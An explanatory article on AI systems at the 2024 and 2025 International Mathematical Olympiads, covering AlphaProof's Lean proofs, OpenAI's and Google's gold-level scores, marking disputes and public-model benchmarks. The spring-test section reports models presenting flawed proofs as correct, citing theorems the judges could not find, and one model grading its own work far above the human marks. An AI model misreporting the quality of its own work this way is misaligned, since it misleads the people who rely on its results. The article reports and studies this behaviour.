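However, the systems were not limited to the students' two sessions of four and a half hours. According to Google DeepMind, they solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Only the seven points for Problem 4 were clearly earned within the students' time limit. Buzzard said that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days. Google DeepMind did not say in its announcement how much hardware it used. More hardware could presumably have reduced the delay, since a search can run on many machines at once.

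One more point would have raised the score to 29, the gold threshold. Hubert said that the team thought AlphaProof might be near an intermediate result on Problem 3 worth one point, and let it run for an extra day, but it made no progress. Problem 3 starts with any finite list of positive integers and extends it by a rule that each new number is the number of times the previous number has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, this gives 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, ... The task is to prove that the numbers in the odd positions, or those in the even positions, eventually repeat in a cycle. In this example, the numbers in the even positions are always 1.

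### Problem 2 and the number ab + 1

Problem 2 is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a equals a fixed value g for all sufficiently large n.

With a = 2 and b = 3, it doesn't seem to settle. For n = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, with greatest common divisor 35. For n = 6 they are 67 and 731, with greatest common divisor 1, and for n = 11 the greatest common divisor is 7. The trick is to look at divisibility by ab + 1, which is 7 in this example:

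1. The number ab + 1 shares no factor with a or b. By Euler's theorem, there is an exponent k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1 when divided by ab + 1, and the same is true of every multiple of k.
2. Let n be one less than a large multiple of k. Then a(aⁿ + b) leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is 0. So ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b, and by the same argument it divides bⁿ + a. If the greatest common divisor has settled on g, then ab + 1 divides g.
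3. Now let n be a large multiple of k. Then aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. Since g divides aⁿ + b, so does ab + 1, and therefore ab + 1 divides b + 1. This is only possible if a = 1. Swapping a and b shows that b = 1 too.

AlphaProof's proof uses the same idea but reverses the order of the last two steps. It first shows that a = b = 1 if ab + 1 divides g, and then shows that ab + 1 does divide g.

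The problem has a short solution once you know to work modulo ab + 1. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on it in about a dozen attempts. Given the hint to work modulo ab + 1 and use Euler's theorem, o4-mini-high wrote a valid proof in prose. AlphaProof had to find the trick without a hint, and the variations may have helped it do so. As an invented example, suppose b = 1. The greatest common divisor of aⁿ + 1 and a + 1 is a + 1 whenever n is odd and at most 2 whenever n is even, so only a = 1 works. The natural proof uses remainders modulo a + 1, which is ab + 1 when b = 1.

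The Lean code is very strange. Floris van Doorn, one of the Lean users who read it in Wieser's thread, called the proofs "incredibly ugly". The proof of Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12. The base case contains all of the substantive argument, and the induction step is trivial because its goal is the same as its hypothesis. This is valid, and van Doorn thought that a student who wrote it would probably still get full marks.

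A plausible explanation is that AlphaProof's reward depended on whether Lean accepted a proof, and a harmless detour doesn't change that. Another user compared it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which would play pointless moves when it was already winning. The developers of Leela, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, had a similar problem and largely fixed it by training the engine to estimate how many moves were left. Myers suggested, more speculatively, that the useless steps may have given AlphaProof more computation before a difficult step, since language models sometimes do better if they can produce filler before an answer.

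The explanatory comments in the published proofs are not AlphaProof's work. Lean experts at Google DeepMind added them for human readers.

### Problem 6 by exhaustion

Problem 6, which Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, reprints, is about functions f that take rational numbers to rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of these equations has to hold:

- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

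The question is how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take as r varies, and the answer is at most two. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x gives an example with two. For this function, the first equation holds whenever the fractional part of x is at least that of y, and the second holds whenever it is at most that of y, so at least one always holds. The value of f(r) + f(−r) is 0 if r is an integer and −2 otherwise.

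Showing that there can't be three values is harder. A proof in the usual human style first works out what kind of function f is. For example:

1. Put y = x. Both equations then say f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x).
2. Suppose f(a) = f(b). Putting x = a and y = b, and using step 1, gives a = b whichever equation holds. So f never takes the same value twice. Step 1 also gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0.
3. Put y = −f(x). Either equation gives f(−f(x)) = −x. Every rational number is therefore a value of f, so f has an inverse, g, and f(−r) = −g(r). The quantity in the question is then f(r) − g(r). Call it d(r).
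4. Put y = g(z). The two equations now say that f(x) + g(z) equals either f(x + z) or g(x + z).
5. Replace x by x + z and z by −z in step 4. This shows that f(x + z) equals f(x) + f(z) or g(x) + f(z). By symmetry, it also equals f(x) + f(z) or f(x) + g(z). If d(x) and d(z) are different, the only option common to both lists is f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z).
6. Suppose d(x) and d(z) are different and neither is 0. By step 5, f(x) + g(z) is f(x + z) − d(z). This is not f(x + z), so by step 4 it must be g(x + z). By the same reasoning, f(x + z) − d(x) is also g(x + z). But then d(x) = d(z), a contradiction.

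So d takes at most one value other than 0. None of these steps is deep, but each depends on the ones before, and many other things to try don't help.

AlphaProof's proof instead repeatedly applies the two equations to particular values. Each application splits the argument into two cases, because either equation might be the one that holds, and AlphaProof continues until it has dealt with every case. The proof seems to establish no general facts about f, not even that f has an inverse.

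This approach suits a computer. Ten such splits could produce as many as 1,024 cases, and a student would lose track of them, but Lean records exactly what is known in each case and what is still to prove. However, a reader learns very little from the result. A person could tidy the proof of Problem 2 by deleting the unnecessary steps, but the proof of Problem 6 would still be a list of cases after similar editing.

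### Problem 5 and translation by hand

Problem 5 needs almost no mathematics to understand. A snail called Turbo wants to get from the top row to the bottom row of a grid with 2024 rows and 2023 columns, moving between neighbouring cells. Every row except the first and last contains exactly one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. If Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top and starts again, remembering where it was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he reaches the bottom.

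The answer is three, which surprises most people. Two are not enough, because the first cell he enters in row 2 might contain a monster, and so might the first cell he enters in row 3 on the next attempt. A strategy for three attempts goes as follows:

- Turbo uses the first attempt to walk along row 2 until he finds its monster. Nothing else in that monster's column can be dangerous.
- If the monster is not at the edge of the grid, he can go around it on the left or on the right to reach the safe cells below. Row 3 has only one monster, so at least one of these two routes works.
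- If the monster is at the edge, say in the first column, he goes down the grid in a staircase, one step right and one step down. If he meets a monster on the way, all the cells to its left in that row are safe. On his last attempt he can cross that row to the first column and go straight down.

About a third of the students got full marks. AlphaProof made no progress, and apparently Google DeepMind's own experts needed more than a day to state the problem in Lean. Lean requires a formal definition of "strategy", even though the word's everyday meaning is obvious. One way is to define an attempt as a path through the grid, and a strategy as a function that takes the results of all attempts so far and returns the next path. The statement then has to specify what it means for such a function to succeed within three attempts wherever the monsters are.

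One Lean user was surprised that a computer would struggle with combinatorics, since it can simulate games and try small cases. Wieser pointed out that simulation can suggest a strategy but doesn't prove that it works, unless it covers everything the opponent could do. Lean can express such a proof. Myers wrote a complete formal solution to Problem 5 by November 2024 and one to Problem 3 by early December. The first was longer than any Olympiad proof then in the two main Lean collections, and the second was longer still.

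People also translated the other problems into Lean for the contest, even though DeepMind had a model that had done millions of translations. A bad translation does little harm in training, where there are many other statements, but on the exam it could lose seven points. Even an expert can easily make a mistake. For instance, the Lean function that counts the values of f(r) + f(−r) in the published statement of Problem 6 returns 0 for an infinite set, so the statement includes a separate condition that the set is finite. Myers warned that people often discover such errors only when they try to write a formal solution, and that the risk was especially high for Problem 5.

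Gowers thought that the program had done the essential mathematics despite the hand translation, and this seems right for the problems it solved. The Lean statement of Problem 1, for example, is nearly a word-for-word version of the original. The translation would not count against the system under the IMO Grand Challenge's rules, under which problems are given in Lean, although AlphaProof would have exceeded the time limit. Hand translation still limits the method, because an expert in Lean must translate every new problem before the system can begin. DeepMind was already testing a natural-language system, which needed no translation, on the same six problems, and said only that the results were promising.

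### Grinding and ingenuity

One reading of these results is that AlphaProof is very good at solving problems through persistence. It solved Problem 6 this way, and Problem 2 needs only one trick followed by routine algebra. The two problems it failed on require a solver to invent a way of thinking about the situation. Students who solved Problem 3 typically drew a diagram to keep track of the sequence, and for Problem 5 they had to try out routes for the snail until they understood the problem. By contrast, a prover can start manipulating an equation immediately.

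Gowers's remark about a "non-obvious construction", which he called well beyond what he had thought possible at the time, seems to suggest the opposite. But Google DeepMind didn't specify in its announcement which construction he meant. It could well be the extra point E that AlphaGeometry 2 added in Problem 4, in which case the remark isn't about AlphaProof. It could also be the function needed in Problem 6 to show that two values are possible. Every complete proof must include such a function, and repeatedly applying the equations to an unknown f will not produce one.

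Even if he meant the function, the two views are compatible. A system that tries a huge number of things and has a perfect checker can find a non-obvious construction without any of the understanding that would lead a person to it. AlphaGeometry 2 found its point E in much this way. "Grinding" fairly describes the long half of the Problem 6 proof, but it fits Problem 2 less well, since AlphaProof found the same idea there that the best human solutions use.

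The failures are also weaker evidence than they look. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, and Myers's formal proofs of both were unusually long. Two problems are too few to show whether AlphaProof lacked the necessary ideas or was working in a language where those ideas are very laborious to write down.

Buzzard doubted that AlphaProof would help with research, because Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, disagreed. Mathematicians often want to know whether a minor statement is true before they build on it, and Morrison argued that a bare "yes" would be very useful for this, even if nobody could follow the proof. Another user added that the answer would have to arrive in reasonable time on a computer that a mathematician could afford.

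Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the five problems AI systems solved at the 2025 Olympiad were all significantly easier than Problem 6, the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024.

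## The gold-level scores of OpenAI and Google in July 2025

The 2025 Olympiad took place in July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points within days of the exam. Each company's language model read the problems in the form the students saw, solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6.

### OpenAI's experimental model

OpenAI announced its result first, on 19 July. Alexander Wei, who led the work, described the system as an experimental reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the posts in which Wei and a colleague, Noam Brown, explained the test. The model received the official problem statements and worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. Three former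 IMO medallists independently marked each proof, and OpenAI counted a score only if all three agreed.

Wei credited the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. The hard part of applying reinforcement learning to proofs is the reward. Brown compared Olympiad proofs with the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it instantly. An Olympiad proof can fill several pages, and Brown said that experts take hours to grade one. AlphaProof avoided this problem by writing in Lean. OpenAI's researchers said that they had new techniques for "hard-to-verify tasks" but didn't explain them. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, listed "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the project's contributions.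 That suggests OpenAI used a trained model as the verifier, as Nvidia's later system did, but OpenAI did not confirm it.

With the extra test-time compute, the model could think for hours, whereas OpenAI's first reasoning model had thought for seconds. It also ran in parallel. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with all three researchers, Brown mentioned a "multi-agent component" but declined to describe it in detail.

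OpenAI's core team spent only about two months on its final push, and built on the work of many others at the company. Its members stressed that the method was not specific to the Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. This is some evidence that the method is general, though it comes from the company itself. Brown wrote that OpenAI had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data, so "general-purpose" may describe the techniques better than the training material.

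OpenAI did not disclose the model's architecture, its training data, how much computation it used, or what each problem cost. It published the proofs, which are written in an odd style. One step of the solution to Problem 3 reads "impossible. So cannot. So indeed:" just before the conclusion. Wei called the style "a little atrocious" and said that the team hadn't worked much on readability. The researchers had considered asking ChatGPT to tidy the proofs, but posted the originals for transparency.

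In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis took the proofs' style as a sign that the model was not a standard language model, and therefore as a reason to doubt that it would be useful across many fields. A simpler explanation is that the model's grammar deteriorated during long training that rewarded proofs for being correct but not for being readable. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who read the proofs closely, thought the phrasing unimportant because the underlying logic was much like a person's.

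### Gemini Deep Think

Google's model was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the result on 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Google had trained this version further with reinforcement learning on data that included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. To prepare it for the contest, Google also gave the model a curated corpus of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems.

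It is unclear how much these aids helped. Vinay Ramasesh of DeepMind said that a Deep Think system without the Olympiad material reached the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. However, five of the 2025 problems were fairly easy by Olympiad standards and the sixth was extremely hard. Two models of quite different ability could both score 35 on that exam, so an equal score doesn't show that the corpus and hints made no difference.

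The approach goes back to the natural-language system, also built on Gemini, that DeepMind tried on the 2024 problems. Google did not explain how much of that experiment carried over to Deep Think, but some people worked on both years' efforts, including Yuri Chervonyi and Trieu Trinh, who had worked on AlphaGeometry 2 and are listed as main contributors for 2025.

AlphaProof seems to have helped as well. A Google representative said it had generated training data for Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a study Google commissioned. During the contest, though, the team used only Gemini. Yi Tay, one of the project's four "captains", discussed that choice in Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*. The episode's notes call the choice bold and summarise the reasoning as, "If one model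 can't do it, can we get to AGI?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.) The team trained the final version in about a week. Professors in Australia typed in the problems as they were released, and the team then had to wait for the students' marks to learn whether its score was worth gold.

Google later published the tests it had used during development. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 problems with short answers and 60 that require proofs. Experts had changed the wording or numbers of many of the problems so that a model could not simply recall a solution. People marked the proofs, and Google released 1,000 of these marks for others to train and test automatic graders. OpenAI published nothing comparable, so much less is known about how it measured its progress. Neither company explained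 its reinforcement learning in enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

### Private and official marking

OpenAI hired its own markers, while Google sent its proofs to IMO coordinators, who mark the students' scripts. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's score of 35 points and said the graders had found its solutions clear and "most of them easy to follow".

Two and a half weeks before the contest, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025) invited Lean users to guess how AI would do. In that thread, Joseph Myers explained what fair marking of prose proofs would require. He said the markers should be coordinators who had just marked the students' work on the same problem. He also said that if a system makes many attempts, the system itself should choose which to submit, rather than its developers. Google's arrangement met the first condition, but OpenAI's did not.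 Neither company described its procedure in enough detail to show whether it met the second.

Some coordinators objected even to calling the grading "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of the graders, recalls that employees of an AI company came to the closing dinner with laptops and asked for marks on the spot. The grader calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting one or two coordinators is not the same as using the contest's own process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* makes the same objection and adds that the marking schemes are confidential and that no formal agreement governed how AI companies took part.

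Neither writer names the company with the laptops. Google may have had a more careful review, since it published two days later with the president's endorsement. But Google noted at the end of its announcement that the IMO had confirmed the answers and had not validated the system or the process behind them. Dolinar likewise said in a closing-day statement that the IMO could not check how much computation a company had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the result. Marcus and Davis wrote that the IMO supervised Google's run, which neither Google nor Dolinar claimed.

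The difference between the two grading arrangements probably matters little for the score. Most disputes in coordination are about partial credit, and both companies submitted complete proofs of five problems. Burnham found no logical gaps. A reader who checked the answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 expected sevens for both companies, though OpenAI's fourth proof "spends a lot of time talking its way around in circles". Some doubt remains because OpenAI had no points to spare. The coordinators applied a harsh marking scheme to Problem 3 that year, and OpenAI's three medallists presumably did not have it.

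### The dispute over the announcement

OpenAI posted its result at about six in the evening in Australia on 19 July, within an hour of the students receiving their medals and before the closing party. Myers raised this at the party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general. Van Huffel allowed Myers to report that the jury and coordinators generally felt it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce so soon. The coordinators wanted companies to wait at least a week. Myers added that OpenAI did not seem to be among the companies that had agreed to cooperate with the IMO, and that probably none of the 91 coordinators had marked its proofs.

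Willison's post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, named after Google's announcement, quotes both companies on when they announced their results. Brown said that OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member, had waited until after the award ceremony as the member asked, and had received no request for a longer delay. Brown added that the IMO had "never approached" OpenAI about a natural-language event, only about the Lean version, which OpenAI declined. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google had waited because the IMO Board originally wanted all companies to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the recognition they deserved.

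The two accounts can both be true. A request that went to the cooperating companies may not have reached OpenAI, and one board member may not have known what the coordinators wanted. Still, OpenAI could have asked more people. It had hired its own markers and did not need the IMO's help, so it had no reason to learn the rules that applied to everyone else.

Google did not fully meet the coordinators' standard either. It had permission to publish on 21 July, but only two days had passed since the ceremony. Harmonic, a start-up that also took part, said that the Board had asked companies to wait until 28 July, and it waited.

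*IMO 2025*, written by a grader, argues that the announcements drew press coverage away from the students, who had worked without the internet or vast computing power. Committee minutes from the International Olympiad in Informatics, IOI (2025), mention the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning for the IOI's own dealings with AI companies.

### Tao and the conditions of the test

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won IMO gold as a teenager, made a more fundamental objection. He wrote that six students who would struggle to win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold if their team leader could change the rules. The leader might give them days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use computers. The students might work together, receive hints, and submit only their best solution to each problem, or quietly withdraw if they had no good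 one. Tao warned against simple comparisons and declined to comment on any result whose method had not been public before the contest.

| Change to the rules | AlphaProof, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time | up to three days | no | no |
| Rewritten problems | yes, in Lean | no | no |
| Tools | Lean | no | no |
| Parallel work | yes | yes | yes |
| Hints | none reported | none, according to OpenAI | general hints and a corpus |
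| Selection among attempts | Lean checks them | not explained | not explained |
| Freedom to stay silent after a bad result | yes | yes | apparently yes |

The 2025 systems worked under conditions much closer to the students' than AlphaProof did. The main remaining difference is that they could make many attempts in parallel and select among them. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Scientific American that choosing the best of many attempts is like letting several students work separately and submit one set of answers, and that this would raise human scores too.

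Others replied that these details matter less than the result. A typical student with every advantage on Tao's list except outside help would still score close to zero, and anyone who uses an AI system can run many copies of it. Burnham had made a similar point about the three days AlphaProof took in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written before the contest. He found whether a system can solve the problems at all more interesting than its speed, because engineers can usually make it faster later.

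This is a good answer to the question of what machines can do. It doesn't help much in comparing OpenAI's model with Google's, or either one with a student, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts they made or what the runs cost. A bigger problem is that the companies could choose not to announce a poor result, so the public may hear only about the lucky runs. But in this case two companies working separately solved the same five problems, which is unlikely to be luck.

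### The first five problems

Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy for the contest and 50 is "brutal". The 2025 paper was very uneven by these ratings, which Burnham used.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | combinatorics and geometry | 5 | cover a triangle of points with lines |
| 2 | geometry | 20 | prove that a line touches a circle |
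| 3 | number theory | 25 | bound a function defined by divisibility |
| 4 | number theory | 15 | find the possible starts of a sequence |
| 5 | algebra | 15 | decide who wins a game with numbers |
| 6 | combinatorics | 50 | tile a grid with few rectangles |

All except Problem 2 ask for an answer as well as a proof, as Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, pointed out.

**Problem 1** concerns the points (a, b) with positive integer coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, which form a triangle with n points along each side. If n different lines together cover all the points, how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle? For every n ≥ 3, the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3.

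The proof relies mostly on counting the points on the triangle's boundary. There are 3n − 3 of them, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two. If no line ran along a side, n lines would cover at most 2n boundary points, which is too few when n is greater than 3. So at least one line runs along a side, and that line isn't sunny. Removing that line and its points leaves a triangle one size smaller and one fewer line. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, where the triangle has only six points.

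People see immediately that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. Burnham observed that both models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this, and he suspected that they lacked spatial intuition and made up for it with extra thinking time.

**Problem 2** starts with two intersecting circles and builds up a complicated diagram. Burnham called it a "total grind". Google's proof is in the style of Euclid, as a contestant's might be, while OpenAI's turns everything into equations and manipulates them for more than 300 lines.

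**Problem 3** was the hardest that either model solved. A function f from positive integers to positive integers is "bonza" if f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function and every n. The condition holds for all a and b, so the natural thing is to try particular values:

1. Put a = b = n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ. In particular, if p is prime, f(p) is 1 or a power of p.
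2. Suppose f(p) > 1 for some odd prime p. Put a = p. By Fermat's little theorem, bᵖ leaves the same remainder as b when divided by p, and the other term leaves the same remainder as f(b). So f(b) and b differ by a multiple of p, for every b.
3. Take any prime q that does not leave remainder 1 when divided by p. By step 2, f(q) can't be 1, so the argument of step 2 applies to q too. There are infinitely many such primes, and f(b) − b is a multiple of all of them. So f(b) = b for every b, and c = 1 is enough for this function.
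4. Otherwise f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. If an odd prime r divided f(n), it would divide n by step 1. Putting a = n and b = r would show that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2, and it is 1 if n is odd.
5. For even n, put a = n and b = 3. Then f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest power of 2 that divides n, so f(n) ≤ 4n.

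To see that 4 is the smallest possible constant, let f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for all other even n. This function is bonza, and f(4) = 4 × 4.

Both models followed roughly this path. It takes care, but each step suggests the next. Chen, who marked this problem at the contest, wrote about it as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. Chen solved it in about an hour while jet-lagged, although a Problem 3 often takes Chen more than four and a half hours. More than 15% of the students solved it, the highest share for any Problem 3 in ten years.

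**Problem 4** is about sequences in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before. Starting from 6 gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 forever. Starting from 12 gives 6 + 4 + 3 = 13, which is prime, so the sequence can't continue. The task is to find every starting value that lets the sequence go on forever, and the proof is mostly careful casework.

In **Problem 5**, Alice and Bazza take turns choosing non-negative numbers. If turn n is Alice's, the sum of all numbers chosen so far, including hers, must be at most λn. If it is Bazza's, the sum of their squares must be at most n. A player who can't move loses. The task is to find the values of λ for which each player can force a win.

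If λ is less than 1/√2, Bazza always chooses the largest number he can. The squares of each pair of moves then add up to exactly 2, so the two numbers add up to at least √2. The total eventually exceeds Alice's limit, leaving her no legal move. If λ is greater than 1/√2, Alice plays 0 for a long time. The limit on squares keeps the total of Bazza's first k numbers to at most k√2, so the gap between Alice's limit and the total grows in proportion to k. She then plays a number equal to the whole gap, and its square exceeds Bazza's limit, leaving him no legal move. At exactly 1/√2, neither player can force a win.

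### Problem 6

In the last problem, Matilda has a 2025×2025 grid and places rectangular tiles on it without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

The obvious idea is to leave a diagonal uncovered and fill the rest of each row with strips, one on each side of the gap. The first and last rows need only one strip each, so this takes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048 tiles. On a 4×4 grid the same method takes six, but five are enough:

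```text
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square. The uncovered squares form a pinwheel around a large square tile. Since 2025 = 45², the pattern also works on the full grid, using 2,112 tiles, about half the obvious answer. Of these, 1,936 are squares of side 45 and 176 are smaller pieces around the edges.

The last step is to show that no arrangement uses fewer tiles than this. Let x be the length of the longest rising sequence of uncovered squares, read from left to right, and y the length of the longest falling one. One can prove, with some effort, that Matilda needs at least 2025 + x + y − 3 tiles. For the diagonal, x and y are 2025 and 1, which gives 4048 again. A classical theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that xy is at least 2025, so x + y is at least 90, and the minimum is 2,112 tiles.

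Only six of the 630 students solved Problem 6 completely, and another 55 earned some credit. Neither AI system scored a point. OpenAI's researchers used a lot of computation on the problem, and the model finally answered "No answer". Wei regarded this as one of the more encouraging signs in the project, because earlier models would usually produce a convincing false proof. This is only one case, but a system that gives up when it can't find a proof saves work for the people who have to check its proofs by hand.

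Wei also said that a person of Wei's ability could not have found the main idea even with months and a big hint. Wei thought the models were good at problems with many small steps and weaker at combinatorics that needs a leap of insight. AlphaProof's two failures in 2024 were also in combinatorics.

### How much 35 points showed

Burnham argued that the contest had revealed little about progress in AI, mainly because of bad luck with the problems. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two others had a problem rated 50. Google had announced in May that Deep Think could solve a problem rated 30 from the 2025 US olympiad. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A language model could therefore get 35 points in 2025 without solving anything harder than machines had solved before, and could score more only by solving something much harder.

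The students' results support this view. Of the 630 contestants, 72 won gold, the largest share since 1981. The most common score was 35, and 26 contestants scored higher. Chen thought comparing the medals of people and computers was more distracting than helpful, and advised readers to try the problems themselves.

Google's development tests suggest that the gold-medal model's 35 points in the contest were higher than it would usually score. The harder half of Google's proof set consists of five complete mock Olympiads, and experts marked the model's answers. The percentages that Luong and colleagues report convert to 32 points out of 42 on an altered version of the 2024 paper, 29 on the 2025 US olympiad, and an average of about 26 on three new papers. A score of 26 would have missed gold in most years. The comparison is rough, because the new papers may be harder than a typical Olympiad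 and the model may have had less thinking time than in the contest.

However, the model was far ahead of its competitors on the same tests. It earned 65.7% of the points on these five papers, while the best model from another company earned 23.3%. Burnham's own forecast also suggests that the progress was significant. Before the contest, Burnham gave a language model only a 5% chance of either solving Problem 3 or 6 or producing a qualitatively creative solution. Problem 3 turned out to be unusually easy, which explains part of the surprise but probably not all of it.

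Burnham did accept that the models had become more reliable. Each could submit only one solution per problem, and all five times it was a complete proof. A student who understands a problem can still lose points through a careless step, and language models had been notorious for such steps. This reliability is arguably the main achievement of 2025, and it depends less on how hard the problems were than on whether the models could judge their own work without Lean.

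It remained doubtful whether the models could find unusual ideas. The version of Deep Think that Google released to the public was weaker than the contest model. Epoch AI gave it ten attempts at each of two problems from 2024, Turbo the snail and the function problem that AlphaProof had solved by exhaustion, and it failed every time. A special model may not have been necessary, at least for the 2025 exam. Within days, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported solving the same five problems with a scaffold around a public version of Gemini.

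## How publicly available models did on the same problems

Outsiders could not run either of the models that scored 35 points in July 2025, and the two companies explained little about them. This makes it hard to tell how much a better underlying model, special training, and many chances to check its work each contributed to the result. Publicly available models can be studied more closely, and several groups tried them on the same six problems and published their methods.

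### The US olympiad in spring 2025

Four months before the IMO, public models were very bad at writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times. Two of four judges independently marked each proof out of 7. All four had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

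Among the models that existed before the exam, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 5%, averaging 10.3 points out of 42. OpenAI's o1-pro and QwQ, a small open-weight model, both averaged 1.2 points, but o1-pro cost $228 to test and QwQ cost 42 cents. The researchers later added newer models, and the best of these, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points. Of the 168 proofs written by the seven weakest models, one earned full marks.

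Many of these models did very well on contests that ask only for a number, and their solutions here reflected training for that format. Problem 5 asks for all positive integers k that make a certain expression an integer. QwQ correctly worked out that every even k qualifies, then gave "2" as its final answer. Other models checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continues. Gemini cited theorems that the judges could not find.

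The models almost always presented their solutions as correct, whereas a student usually knows whether a solution works. The exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it had no rigorous proof.

The models were also poor at grading proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution and asked them to grade the proofs that human judges had marked. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own work 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human judges. A newer model, o4-mini, was closer to the human marks overall but favoured OpenAI's models, giving o1-pro 12.8 points instead of 1.2. These results were discouraging for anyone hoping to build a system that writes proofs in natural language, since such a system needs a verifier.

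### MathArena's test on the 2025 Olympiad

Many of the same researchers run MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems come out. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project tested models on the 2025 IMO, giving them more help than in the spring test. For each submission, a model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them itself, two at a time, in a knockout tournament. Two human judges marked only the winning proof. Each model made four submissions per problem, so it wrote 128 proofs for each one.

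| Model | Total | Cost per exam | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $54 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
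| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 2.9 | $15 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 came out after the contest, so Gemini's 13.3 is the best score by a model that could not have seen the problems. That was below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. Oddly, Gemini averaged 5 points on Problem 3, the hardest of the first five for people, but only 1 on Problem 1, the easiest.

The tournament seems to have raised the models' scores a lot. One judge looked briefly at some of the unfiltered proofs, found many of them very weak, and estimated that the models would have scored below 10%, or about 4 points, without the selection. The judge also noticed that some of the rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors. If that holds generally, the models were selecting for correctness rather than polish, which is unexpected given the grading results from the spring.

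### A loop of drafts and bug reports

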